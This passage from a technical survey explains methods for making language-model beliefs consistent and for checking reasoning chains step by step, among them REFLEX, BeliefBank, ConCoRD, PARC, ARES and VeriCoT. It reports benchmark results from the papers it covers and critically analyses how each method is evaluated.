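Suppose the model accepts "the pipe is metal" (0.90), "metals conduct" (0.95) and the rule that these two premises entail "the pipe conducts" (0.90). But it rejects "the pipe conducts" with a confidence of 0.60. These four judgments are inconsistent, and giving up any one of them removes the conflict. The middle column of the table shows the penalty for each change.

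| Change | Cost with these weights | Cost with altered weights |
|---|---|---|
| Accept "the pipe conducts" | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Reject "the pipe is metal" | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Break the rule | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Reject "metals conduct" | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Penalties add up, so making two changes never has a lower total penalty than making just one of them. The solver marks "the pipe conducts" as true, at a penalty of 0.60, and all three statements then have the right value.

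The last column shows a model that is barely confident that the pipe is metal (0.55) and almost certain, wrongly, that it does not conduct (0.97). The lowest-weight repair now rejects "the pipe is metal". The beliefs are consistent again, but two of the three are now wrong instead of one. The lower confidence in the premise would have caused this even if the last weight had stayed at 0.60.

More evidence can restore the right answer. Suppose the model also accepts that a current flowed through the pipe (0.80) and that this entails that the pipe conducts (0.90). To keep rejecting "the pipe conducts", the solver must now reject both the metal premise and the current measurement, for a total penalty of 0.55 + 0.80 = 1.35. The penalty for accepting the statement is 0.97, so the solver accepts it. Entailer could not have combined the two arguments, because it uses only the best proof of each statement.

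REFLEX rescales the model's raw confidences, which cluster near 0 and 1, into penalties for changing a belief or breaking a support rule. It converts a belief's confidence c into e^(9(c−1)), which turns 0.90 into 0.41 and 0.60 into 0.03. The conversion for support rules is steeper and turns 0.90 into 0.03. Breaking a rule that the model accepts at 0.90 therefore carries about the same penalty as changing a belief that it holds at 0.60. Kassner and colleagues tuned these settings on EntailmentBank's development questions, and the settings help determine which beliefs REFLEX keeps.

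### Consistency rose and accuracy did not

Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX on 339 questions from EntailmentBank, 500 from OpenBookQA and 784 from QuaRTz. To measure consistency, they take all the rules whose premises the system accepts and compute the percentage whose conclusion it also accepts:

```
consistency  =  1 − (rules with accepted premises and a rejected conclusion)
                    ────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
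                                 (rules with accepted premises)
```

| Test | Consistency, model alone (%) | Consistency, REFLEX (%) | Accuracy, model alone (%) | Accuracy, REFLEX (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0 | 96.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 88.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| QuaRTz | 85.7 | 96.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 |

Accuracy changed by at most five questions on each test, so REFLEX neither helped nor hurt. On the EntailmentBank development questions, accuracy rose from 78.6% to 81.8%, but the researchers had tuned the settings on those questions.

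Some gain in consistency was almost inevitable, because the solver is designed to avoid breaking rules and the measure counts broken rules. The measure also ignores rules whose premises the system rejects. In the bad repair above, the system rejects "the pipe is metal", so the measure ignores the rule and the wrong answer does not lower the consistency score. A system that rejected every statement would never break a support rule, although REFLEX's other rules prevent this.

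Much of the gain in consistency seems to come from making the model's answers to a statement and its negation agree, which does not require any premises. On the development questions, consistency was 87.5% for the model alone and 96.1% for the full system. When Kassner and colleagues hid the support rules from the solver but still measured consistency on the full graph, it fell only to 93.8%. Hiding the negation rules lowered it further, to 90.4%.

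The researchers also examined 50 EntailmentBank questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30% of them, an important rule was missing. One question asks which organ a human cannot survive losing, and REFLEX chose a lung over the liver because its graph lacked the fact that people have two lungs. Another 30% or so involved false beliefs that the solver failed to correct. In one, the model correctly rejected the statement that river deltas could always provide fresh water. But it was highly confident that a river delta is a kind of reservoir and that a reservoir could always provide fresh water, so the solver changed the right answer to a wrong one.

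About 10% of the errors involved bad rules. For example, from "some animals catch their prey with trickery" and "a spider is a kind of animal", the model inferred that spiders catch their prey with trickery. The measure counts consistency with a bad rule like this the same as consistency with a valid one, even though it isn't desirable.

### Where the rules come from

Three earlier systems also use a weighted solver to revise a model's answers, but they get their rules from other sources. In *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), people selected and checked 2,612 rules based mainly on ConceptNet, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" and "if X is a dog, X is not a bird". The system asks Macaw, a question-answering model, about 12,525 statements on 85 animals and plants, and stores the answers in a permanent memory for the solver to revise.

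Macaw accepted about 98% of the true statements but also many false ones, including "a poodle is a bathroom". Most of the statements are false, so a system could score well on plain accuracy by rejecting everything. The researchers therefore used F1, which compares the statements the system accepts with the true ones. The solver raised F1 from 69.3% to 85.8% and consistency from 72.5% to 96.0%.

The test favoured the solver, however. People labelled only some of the statements as true or false, and the researchers inferred the other labels by applying the same rules that the solver enforces, so making the answers obey those rules also moves them towards the answer key. The rules were also well suited to correcting Macaw's errors. For example, Macaw labelled both "a pine is a plant" and "a pine is a vertebrate" as true. The solver changed the second to false because changing the first would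 have conflicted with many other beliefs, such as that a pine is a tree.

Many weak rules can also add up to a wrong answer. Macaw correctly rejected "a rat is a cat", but it accepted that rats catch mice and have tails. BeliefBank includes weak backward rules, such as one from having a tail to being a dog, a cat or some other animal with a tail, to make the solver less likely to reject everything. Together, such rules outweighed the strong rule against rats being felines, and the solver concluded that a rat is a cat.

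Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) introduced ConCoRD in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*. It compares pairs of answers using a separate model trained to judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, so it does not need hand-written rules. If a model names Tbilisi as the capital of both Afghanistan and Georgia, for example, the entailment model can mark the two answers as contradictory. The solver may then change the answer for Afghanistan to Kabul, the original model's next choice.

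On BeliefBank's data, ConCoRD raised the F1 of a large version of Macaw from 83.1% to 91.4% and its consistency from 83.5% to 92.0%. With the hand-written rules instead, the same solver reached a higher consistency, 93.4%, but an F1 of only 86.2%, another case in which the more consistent answers were less accurate. Mitchell and colleagues call this result surprising and suggest that estimating and filtering the relations may work better than rigidly applying fixed rules.

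Which kind of relation mattered more depended on the model. When ConCoRD used only contradictions, the smaller Macaw kept most of its gain, but with only entailments its F1 fell to 82.7%, slightly below its baseline. For a 3-billion-parameter version, entailments mattered much more than contradictions.

*Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) gets its rules from a model's explanations. The method asks OpenAI's GPT-3 to explain why a statement is true and also why it is false, and then to do the same for each explanation. Given "Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars", the model might write "False, because Captain Kirk is a character in Star Trek". This provides a new statement, that Captain Kirk is a character in Star Trek, and a rule that if the new statement is true, the original is false.

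The method keeps a branch only if GPT-3 gives opposite answers to the statement at its end and to that statement's negation. If the model gives "true" a probability of p for the statement and q for its negation, the statement's weight is (p − q)/(p + q). Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 give a weight of 0.5, whereas 0.8 for both gives 0, because accepting both is no evidence for either. An entailment model then compares every pair of statements in the tree and supplies the rules that the solver uses.

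Jung and colleagues report accuracy on true-or-false questions rather than the consistency measure that the other papers use. On the development questions of Com2Sense, a test of common sense, maieutic prompting scored 72.5%, compared with 61.4% for a majority vote over 20 chains of thought from the same model. The scores were 69.5% and 60.8% on a second question set, and 85.2% and 70.5% on a third. When the researchers replaced the entailment model's rules with rules based on GPT-3's own probabilities, the Com2Sense score fell to 65.6%, so the separate model accounted for about 7 points of the 11-point gain.

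| System | Source of the rules | Consistency before and after (%) | Accuracy or F1 before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank | People, mainly from ConceptNet | 72.5 → 96.0 | F1 69.3 → 85.8 |
| ConCoRD | A separate entailment model | 83.5 → 92.0 | F1 83.1 → 91.4 |
| Maieutic prompting | The model's explanations and a separate entailment model | – | Accuracy 58.1 → 72.5 |
| REFLEX (EntailmentBank) | The model's own premises and its judgments of them | 87.0 → 96.1 | Accuracy 79.4 → 79.9 |

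The "before" figure for maieutic prompting is GPT-3's score when it answers without an explanation. The rows use different models and mostly different questions, so the sizes of their gains are not comparable. Even BeliefBank and ConCoRD, which share a dataset, report very different starting scores.

Still, the three systems that bring in rules or judgments from outside the model became more accurate, while REFLEX, which has the model judge its own rules, did not. This may be because a model's mistakes about rules tend to match its mistakes about facts, whereas an outside source makes different mistakes. But maieutic prompting kept some of its advantage without the entailment model, so outside rules can't be the whole explanation.

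An advantage of REFLEX's rules is that they can require several premises together, as a hyperedge does, whereas ConCoRD and maieutic prompting compare statements only two at a time.

### The network stays the same

None of these repairs changes the network. In the pipe example, the solver changes the stored value of "the pipe conducts" but not the model's weights, so the model will still answer "no" if we ask it the question again without the graph.

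A stored repair can affect the model's later answers if the system puts it in the prompt. BeliefBank has an optional feedback step that does this with three earlier beliefs. Macaw wrongly answered that swallows have gills, but it answered "no" when the prompt included "swallows are not fish". Without the solver, adding randomly chosen beliefs about the same animal or plant raised F1 from 69.3% to 77.8% but left consistency unchanged at about 72%. Adding the beliefs most likely to conflict with the new answer raised F1 to 79.5% and consistency to 81.0%. A false belief in the prompt can also cause new errors. When the prompt included Macaw's earlier mistake, "a poodle is not a mammal", Macaw no longer answered that a poodle is a dog.

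ConCoRD can also use a new fact without changing the network. When asked for Australia's first capital, the question-answering model preferred Canberra. Mitchell and colleagues then gave the entailment model, but not the question-answering model, a sentence stating that Melbourne was the first capital, and the solver switched the answer to Melbourne.

A repaired graph therefore explains the answer given by REFLEX as a whole, not the answer the model would give on its own. Even within REFLEX, a displayed chain of premises may omit part of the reason for the answer, since the solver weighs hundreds of statements together. One can test a chain by deleting one of its rules and solving again, which takes almost no time once the graph exists. If the answer stays the same, that rule was not necessary.

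Kassner and colleagues suggest passing the repairs back to the model, for example by training it further on the corrected beliefs, but leave this to future work. This training would also teach the model bad repairs, such as the one about river deltas. A model that learned to accept "the pipe conducts" might still accept "the pipe is an electrical insulator", so a test would have to include related statements that were not in the training data. In the earlier BeliefBank work, Kassner and colleagues avoided further training because it can disrupt a model's performance on other tasks, and they noted that previous attempts to train models for consistency had brought little or no gain in accuracy.

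More recent work does train language models together with solvers. In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) first train a model on worked examples that use a solver, then reward it for using the solver well on logic problems. They report substantial improvements, including on kinds of problem outside the training data. But the solver works on the conditions of a given problem, not on the model's own beliefs about the world, so the result does not show whether training on repaired beliefs would make a model more consistent.

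The models in the four belief-revision papers are also old. Kassner and colleagues expected REFLEX to reduce inconsistency in larger models such as ChatGPT but had not tested it on them. A stronger model might leave fewer conflicts to repair. It might also assign more confidence to its remaining false beliefs, which would make the solver more likely to change the true beliefs that conflict with them.

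## Premise links added to a chain of thought

A language model's chain of thought does not ordinarily show which earlier steps each new step relies on. Someone checking step 9 has to work out whether it uses step 2, step 7 or a number from the question. The model can cite the premises of each step as it writes, or a second pass over the finished text can look for them.

### Citing premises while writing

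Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo write in a format called Natural Program. The model first numbers the statements in the question. It then numbers each reasoning step and lists the step's premises in brackets:

```
#1              March rainfall: 0.81 inches.
#2              April was 0.35 inches drier than March.
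#3              Wanted: the rainfall for April.
#4 (by #1 #2)   0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46 inches
```

The premises in brackets should be the smallest set the step needs, which makes them a support set. The format allows unlisted background knowledge, so a step about eating apples in November can use the fact that November has 30 days.

The same model then checks each step separately, using only that step and the premises it cites. A chain passes if all its steps pass. Ling and colleagues tested this check on six tasks, mostly arithmetic, with 50 sound and 50 faulty examples from each.

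| What the checker received | Sound reasoning accepted (%) | Faulty reasoning rejected (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole ordinary chain at once | 97 | 7 | 52 |
| One step with every earlier statement | 66 | 48 | 57 |
| One step with its cited premises | 85 | 54 | 69 |
| The same, without a worked example of a check | 75 | 31 | 53 |

When GPT-3.5-turbo received a whole chain, it approved nearly everything. That row uses chains written without the format, so the fairest comparison is between the second and third rows, where removing the uncited statements added 12 points. In the last row, the shorter context did not help unless the model also had an example to follow. The check caught only 6% of the faulty examples on a task that involves joining the last letters of words. Each step of that task depends on all the earlier ones, so there is little to leave out.

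Filtering answers with this check did not make them more accurate. Ling and colleagues sampled ten chains per question, discarded those with a failed step, and took the most common answer among the rest. This did slightly worse than a vote among all ten, partly because the check rejects right answers that have bad citations. On the rainfall question, for example, GPT-3.5-turbo got the right answer, 0.46, but cited only #2, although the 0.81 comes from #1. The check can also miss a misread question, as it did when the model was asked how many pennies a girl had and converted her ten quarters into 250 pennies.

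### Finding the premises afterwards

Natural Program works only if the model writes in the required format. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, instead add links to a chain that a model has already written. Their method, PARC, defines the premises Pᵢ of a step sᵢ as a set of earlier steps that meets two conditions:

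```
verifiability   F(sᵢ | Pᵢ) = 1
minimality      F(sᵢ | Pᵢ without sⱼ) = 0     for every premise sⱼ in Pᵢ
```

F is 1 if the step can be verified from the given premises and 0 otherwise. Together, the conditions define a support set. In the labelled data, the question is step 0 and can itself be a premise, whereas Liu and colleagues count only the reasoning steps.

In practice, PARC asks a language model for the premises instead of searching for the smallest set that satisfies these equations. It can do this in two ways. The aggregative method gives the model the question and all the steps so far, and asks for every premise of the next step at once. The dyadic method asks about one earlier step at a time, so a ten-step chain takes 45 queries. Pairwise questions are also awkward when a step depends on several premises together, because the model has to judge whether a single earlier step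 would be part of a sufficient set.

### An inherited error, step by step

Suppose a school buys 6 boxes of 12 pens at $2 a pen, and 5 notebooks at $3 each. It spends $159, but a model makes a mistake in its first step and ends up with $139:

| Step | Premises | Checks on the step itself | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 6 × 12 = 62 pens | Question | Fails | Native error |
| 2. 62 × $2 = $124 | Question, step 1 | Passes | Accumulation error |
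| 3. 5 × $3 = $15 | Question | Passes | Correct |
| 4. $124 + $15 = $139 | Steps 2 and 3 | Passes | Accumulation error |

PARC uses a language model to check each step twice. The model first looks for a mathematical error, given only the step itself. It then judges whether the step is logically consistent with its premises. A step that fails either check has a native error.

A graph search then follows the premise links without querying the model again. If a step passed both checks but has a faulty premise, the search labels it an accumulation error. Step 4 doesn't cite step 1, but it inherits the error through step 2. Step 3 stays correct even though it comes after the mistake, and a method that discards everything after the first error would lose it. To repair the chain, we only need to correct step 1 and redo steps 2 and 4.

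### PERL and its labels

To test PARC, Mukherjee and colleagues built a dataset called PERL from four collections of maths problems, including GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to generate the chains. They sampled chains with right and wrong answers, then had GPT-4o insert errors into some of the correct ones and adjust the later steps to match. PERL has 607 chains: 203 with right answers, 214 with wrong answers and 190 with inserted errors.

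OpenAI's o1-preview labelled the premises of each step and then the errors. It marked 764 steps as native errors and 741 as accumulation errors, so about half of the faulty steps inherited their error from earlier steps. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand and disagreed with the premise labels in 4 and the error labels in 5. The premise labels usually differed by including an extra step, while the mistakes in the error labels had no clear pattern. The disagreement rate for error labels was 7%, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 15%. PERL scores therefore measure agreement with o1-preview's labels, which are mostly but not always right.

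### Why recall matters more than precision

The next table shows how well four models found premises with the aggregative method. Precision is the percentage of a model's listed premises that o1-preview had also labelled as premises. Recall is the percentage of the premises labelled by o1-preview that the model listed.

| Model | GSM8K precision (%) | GSM8K recall (%) | MATH precision (%) | MATH recall (%) |
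|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.64 | 89.33 | 51.00 | 82.40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.26 | 97.55 | 69.80 | 96.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.42 | 63.53 | 55.87 | 59.73 |
| GPT-4o | 85.93 | 94.42 | 69.40 | 89.78 |

Mukherjee and colleagues consider recall the more important measure. If PARC omits step 1 from the premises of step 2 in the pen example, the checker does not have the source of the 62 and may label step 2 a native error. If it passes step 2 instead, the graph search has no link from the error in step 1 to step 2, so steps 2 and 4 both count as correct. An extra premise does less harm because the step can still be verified.

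Extra premises can still cause false alarms. If PARC lists step 1 as a premise of step 3, the search labels step 3 an accumulation error, even though $15 is correct. Even Llama 3.1 70B had only about 70% precision on MATH, so roughly three in ten of its links were unnecessary by o1-preview's standard.

On GSM8K chains with right answers, the dyadic method raised GPT-4o's recall from 93.66% to 99.01% but lowered its precision from 89.38% to 75.32%. On chains with wrong answers, both recall and precision fell. The models often accepted premises of premises, such as marking step 1 as a direct premise of step 4 when step 4 relied on it only through another step.

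### Gains and false alarms

Mukherjee and colleagues compared PARC with a baseline in which the same model receives the question and all the steps so far, and labels the current step in one query. Both methods classified each step as correct, a native error or an accumulation error. The PARC scores below use premises that the models identified themselves.

| Model | GSM8K, full context (%) | GSM8K, PARC (%) | MATH, full context (%) | MATH, PARC (%) |
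|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.60 | 64.53 | 60.20 | 54.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.37 | 81.92 | 69.77 | 75.45 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63.11 | 80.56 | 67.52 | 77.28 |
| GPT-4o | 68.52 | 79.82 | 66.52 | 76.45 |

The largest improvement was in finding accumulation errors, which are inherited from earlier steps. On GSM8K chains with wrong answers, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 12% of these errors correctly with the full context and 57.54% with PARC. Its accuracy on native errors rose from 60.87% to 75.25%. But its accuracy on correct steps fell from 96.79% to 88.78%, so it wrongly labelled more of them as errors.

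The false alarms were more frequent on harder problems. On MATH chains with right answers, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 96.24% to 77.91%, and the 8B model's fell from 90.61% to 50.96%. The 8B model's drop explains why it did worse overall on MATH with PARC. It seems to have been bad at judging the steps themselves. Poor premise-finding was not the main cause, because the model still scored only 56.47% on MATH when given o1-preview's premises.

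o1-preview's premises made little difference for the larger models too. Llama 3.1 70B scored 81.46% on GSM8K with them and 81.92% with its own. The same model did better at finding inserted errors than natural ones (86.22% against 74.51%), so tests that rely on inserted errors may overstate how well a checker works.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from narrowing the context, because PARC also splits the judgment into separate queries and uses a graph search to find inherited errors, while the baseline does everything at once. Running PARC with the full context and no other changes would isolate the effect of narrowing it. Ling and colleagues' 12-point gain is better evidence that a shorter context helps, although it comes from a much older model.

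### The links describe the text

A PARC link from step 1 to step 2 means that a reader needs step 1 to verify step 2, not that the model used step 1 when it wrote step 2. In PERL, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the chains, other models identified the premises, and o1-preview supplied the reference labels. The premise identification and labeling used only the text of the chains, not measurements of the computation in Llama 3.1 8B.

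If a model had memorized the pen total of $159 and wrote four correct steps to match, PARC would still label every step correct. Only an intervention, such as changing the number of pens in step 1, could show that the total did not depend on the steps.

Natural Program differs slightly because the model writes each citation before the step it supports, so the citation could influence the step. But the model can still attend to every earlier statement, even those it did not cite. Natural Program hides the uncited statements from the checker, whereas FaiRR and Selection-Inference hide them from the module that writes the conclusion. In the rainfall example, the citation was visibly incomplete because 0.81 appeared in a step that cited only #2. If nothing in the step had revealed the missing premise, the check could have passed the step.

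### Checking without selected premises

Finding minimal premises may not be worthwhile for ordinary prose. *Graph of Verification*, by Fang, Zhang and colleagues, lets the user choose how much text to check at once and how much earlier text to supply with it. The method checks premises before conclusions and stops at the first error.

Fang and colleagues used the narrowest settings on number triangles, where each row contains the sums of neighbouring numbers in the row above. The checker received one addition at a time with its two inputs. A triangle with eight starting numbers needs 28 additions, and half of the triangles had one wrong digit in a result. The F1 score here is the harmonic mean of how often the checker approves a correct solution and how often it finds the first error in a faulty one. With eight starting numbers, Qwen2.5-72B scored 98.1% with this method and 49.5% when it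 checked the whole triangle at once. The structure of the triangle supplies the premise links, so this test does not involve finding them.

Fang and colleagues tested ordinary prose with ProcessBench, a set of maths solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step. Here Graph of Verification checks one paragraph at a time, with all the earlier paragraphs that passed as context. It doesn't select premises, so the graph is effectively a line. Each cell below gives F1 on GSM8K, then on MATH.

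| Model | Whole solution at once (%) | PARC (%) | Graph of Verification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.3 / 34.6 | 47.0 / 43.3 | 58.0 / 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.8 / 49.4 | 70.0 / 66.5 | 78.1 / 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75.6 / 60.7 | 74.1 / 66.5 | 80.3 / 75.2 |

Graph of Verification beat PARC in every comparison. Fang and colleagues attribute this to PARC's fragile premise extraction, but on PERL the larger models did about as well with their own premises as with o1-preview's. Another possible explanation is that ProcessBench gives credit only for finding the first error. Inherited errors, on which PARC improved most, always come later. The text before the first error is also sound, so it is safer to supply all of it. PARC's code was not yet available, so Fang and colleagues took its scores from a public rebuttal by its developers. Differences in prompts may therefore also have contributed.

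Graph of Verification also rejects some correct solutions. On a third dataset, which contains Olympiad problems, it raised Llama 3.3 70B's F1 from 46.0% to 60.5%, but the share of correct solutions that the model accepted fell from 90.0% to 64.6%.

### Background facts as premises

Outside maths, many steps rely on facts that do not appear in the question. *Dependency Matters* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents GRiD, which uses a graph where knowledge nodes contain these facts and reasoning nodes contain the conclusions drawn from them. In the November example, "November has 30 days" would be a premise that a reader could see and dispute. A small verifier then checks each reasoning step against its premises.

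Wen and colleagues report substantial gains in accuracy, consistency and faithfulness on four benchmarks, including CommonsenseQA and GPQA. They also report better performance when the verifier is added to an existing model at inference time. The verifier tests whether a step follows from its premises, so a step can pass even if the model reached it in another way.

A reasoning step can follow from its listed premises and still be wrong because a premise is false. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that wrongly dates the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope to 1992 and then computes 2025 − 1992. The paper's system, ReasonDiag, finds premises with PARC's aggregative method, searches the web for evidence about factual claims, and checks the logic with a solver. If the evidence is conflicting or missing, ReasonDiag marks the claim as an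 error and leaves the user to decide, which catches more errors but adds false alarms. It is intended for traces of dozens to more than a hundred steps. Models often revise earlier claims in such traces, so the links need finer labels than "premise" or "not a premise".

### Carrying doubt from premise to conclusion

PARC's labels are binary. If it wrongly rejects step 1, it also marks every step that depends on step 1 as faulty, however uncertain that judgment was. Some systems therefore attach probabilities to the graph. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) has a model rate its confidence in each premise link from 0 to 1 and leave out links below 0.3. *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) merges similar steps from several chains into one graph. It estimates each step's probability of success independently, so a step with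 a doubtful premise can still receive a high probability.

ARES, which You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, introduced, does carry the doubt forward. An entailment model gives each claim a score between 0 and 1 based on the earlier claims that ARES has kept. ARES then keeps the new claim as a possible premise with a probability equal to that score. The claim's final score τ is an average over all the sets of earlier claims that ARES might have kept:

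```
τ(claim)  =  Σ  Pr(ARES keeps this set) × E(claim | this set)      over all possible sets
```

In the pen example, suppose the entailment model gives step 1, "6 × 12 = 62", a score of 0.20. It gives step 2 a score of 0.95 if ARES has kept step 1, and 0 otherwise, so τ for step 2 is 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19. Step 3 scores 0.98 either way. Step 4 scores 0.95 if ARES has kept both steps 2 and 3, and 0 otherwise, so its τ is 0.19 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.18. The low score for step 1 therefore lowers τ for steps 2 and 4 but not for step 3.

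Because ARES averages over sets of claims, a conclusion with two independent reasons can keep a high score even when one reason is doubtful. But ARES does not produce premise links, because the entailment model receives all the kept claims together.

The number of possible sets doubles with each additional claim, so ARES samples them. Each run goes through the chain once and keeps or drops each claim at random according to its score. For a chain of ten steps, 265 runs are enough to put every estimate within 0.1 of τ with 90% probability. ARES reuses the answers to repeated queries, so it calls the model less often.

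The table below compares ARES with two simpler checks, all using GPT-4o-mini. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for sound and unsound steps.

| Benchmark | ARES (%) | Each step with all earlier claims (%) | Whole chain at once (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench (maths) | 64.0 | 59.6 | 64.3 |
| DeltaBench (long reasoning chains) | 70.8 | 69.9 | 38.1 |
| ClaimTrees (artificial logic) | 90.3 | 49.1 | 62.8 |
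| CaptainCookRecipes (cooking steps) | 63.3 | 42.8 | 53.0 |

ARES had its largest lead on ClaimTrees, which You and colleagues designed to contain propagated errors. In one example, a chain derives SG using a nonexistent rule, then correctly applies a real rule to SG. Both simpler checks accepted the second step, while ARES gave it a score of 0. On PRMBench and DeltaBench, ARES did about as well as the better of the two simpler checks. You and colleagues explain that errors propagate less in those datasets and that the labels don't always mark propagated errors. With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, ARES scored 49.8% on DeltaBench, while checking each step against only the given information scored 57.9%.

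The "guarantees" in the paper's title apply to the sampling, not to the entailment model's scores. If that model scores a bad inference at 0.95, more runs will only estimate the wrong value of τ more precisely.

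## Premises checked by a logic solver

Most of the checks on premise links described so far rely on a neural network to judge whether a step follows, and the network can accept a bad inference. A logic solver can prove that one formula follows from others, but it can't take English as input. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a language model to translate each step of a chain of thought into a formula, and a solver to check whether the step follows.

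### From a sentence to a verdict

VeriCoT keeps a list of established statements, which starts out empty, and goes through the chain one step at a time:

1. The language model translates the step into a formula.
2. The solver, a program called Z3, tests whether the established statements contradict the formula.
3. If they don't, it tests whether they entail the formula. If they do, the step joins the list.
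4. If they do neither, the step is open. The language model then proposes premises from the question, a source document or common knowledge, and translates them too. VeriCoT discards any premise that contradicts the established statements, joins the rest with "and", and has the solver test the step again.

A solver of this kind looks for a way to make a set of formulas true together. To test for entailment, it checks the established statements together with the negation of the step. If they cannot all be true, the established statements entail the step. To test for contradiction, it checks the statements with the step itself instead of its negation.

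The solver can't connect the translations unless they use the same symbols throughout, so the model first tries to express each step with the symbols declared for earlier steps. If a symbol is missing, such as one for age, the model declares it and tries again, up to three times.

### Does Charlie qualify for benefits?

In the paper's main example, a document states that a child qualifies for benefits if they are under 21 and live with a parent. The question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies in 2023. In the formulas below, ∀ means "for every", ∃ "there is some", ∧ "and", and → "if … then".

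```
step 1    Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob.
formula   birthYear(charlie) = 2005 ∧ LivesWith(charlie, bob) ∧ Parent(bob, charlie)
premise   the same formula (from the question)
verdict   open, then entailed

step 2    Charlie is at most 18 in 2023.
formula   age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18
premise   ∀x,y. age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x) (common knowledge)
verdict   open, then entailed

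step 3    A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies.
formula   ∀x. (age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 ∧ ∃y. LivesWith(x, y) ∧ Parent(y, x)) → Qualifies(x)
premise   ∀x. (age(x, 2023) < 21 ∧ ∃y. LivesWith(x, y) ∧ Parent(y, x)) → Qualifies(x)
          (from the document)
verdict   open, then entailed

step 4    Therefore, Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023.
formula   Qualifies(charlie)
premise   none needed
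verdict   entailed
```

At step 2, the established statements give Charlie's birth year but contain nothing about ages. The new premise limits his age to at most 2023 − 2005 = 18. At step 3, the document's rule covers everyone under 21, which includes anyone 18 or younger. Step 4 applies that rule to the facts from the first two steps. If the chain had ended with "Charlie does not qualify", the solver would have found a contradiction.

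Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would also report "Charlie is at most 15" as inconsistent, but by their own definitions that step is only unsupported. The premise about ages sets an upper limit of 18, and a 14-year-old Charlie would satisfy both the premise and the step. A contradiction would require a lower limit. For example, a premise that a person's age is at least the year minus their birth year minus one would make Charlie at least 17.

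### What VeriCoT reports when a step fails

| Failure | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The established statements entail that the step is false | A step says that certain membrane channels admit large drug molecules, but the premises limit them to smaller ones |
| Ungrounded | The model found no acceptable premises that would make the step follow | A puzzle says that the mouse eats the tiger, and a step adds that nothing else eats anything |
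| Untranslatable | The model could not express the step in the solver's language | "There might be jurisdictional implications" |

Ungrounded steps were the most common failure. The one in the table is false, because the puzzle also includes the fact that the rabbit eats the dog. VeriCoT tests for contradictions before it looks for new premises, so it labels a step ungrounded if the step conflicts with a fact that isn't yet on its list. The published algorithm still adds ungrounded steps to the established statements, so later steps can pass by relying on them, although the chain as a whole fails.

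### Verified chains and right answers

Feng and colleagues ran VeriCoT with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, on 400 ProofWriter puzzles, 340 biomedical questions from BioASQ and 367 tax-law questions from SARA. The fourth column below is calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Test | Chains verified (%) | Right answers among verified chains (%) | Right answers among the other chains (%) | Right answers overall (%) |
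|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2 | 94.1 | 61 | 75.8 |
| BioASQ | 25.3 | 84.3 | 80 | 81.4 |
| SARA | 15.2 | 87.0 | 79 | 80.0 |

The paper calls verification a strong predictor of a right answer. That holds for ProofWriter, whose puzzles translate easily into logic. On the other two tests, only about 86 and 56 chains passed, and the differences of 4 and 8 points could be due to chance. A failed check is also weak evidence about the answer. On SARA, more than four in five of the right answers came with chains that VeriCoT did not verify.

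Nearly all the verified chains needed premises that the language model supplied. When Feng and colleagues turned off premise generation, the share of verified chains fell to 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA. On ProofWriter, a simpler method that translated and labelled the steps directly was slightly more reliable, with right answers in 96.1% of the chains it verified, but it verified only 10% of the chains.

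### Using the verdicts for revision and training

VeriCoT's errors can also go back to the model, along with the formulas and premises, so that it can rewrite its chain. After one such revision, more chains passed, but accuracy barely changed:

| Test | Verified before and after (%) | Right answers before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2 → 60.1 | 75.8 → 74.1 |
| BioASQ | 25.3 → 33.4 | 81.4 → 82.0 |
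| SARA | 15.2 → 25.2 | 80.0 → 81.4 |

Revision therefore made the reasoning easier to verify without making the answers noticeably better. One tax-law chain passed because the model deleted its sentence about possible jurisdictional implications. The answer didn't need that sentence, but the same kind of revision could remove a caveat that matters.

Training on verified chains helped somewhat more. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on chains written by Claude. It scored 51.1% on ProofWriter and 79.7% on BioASQ with verified chains, compared with 47.3% and 78.5% with randomly chosen ones. They attribute the gain to verified chains more often reaching the right answer. Someone with an answer key could select chains with right answers directly, so the method is most useful when no key exists.

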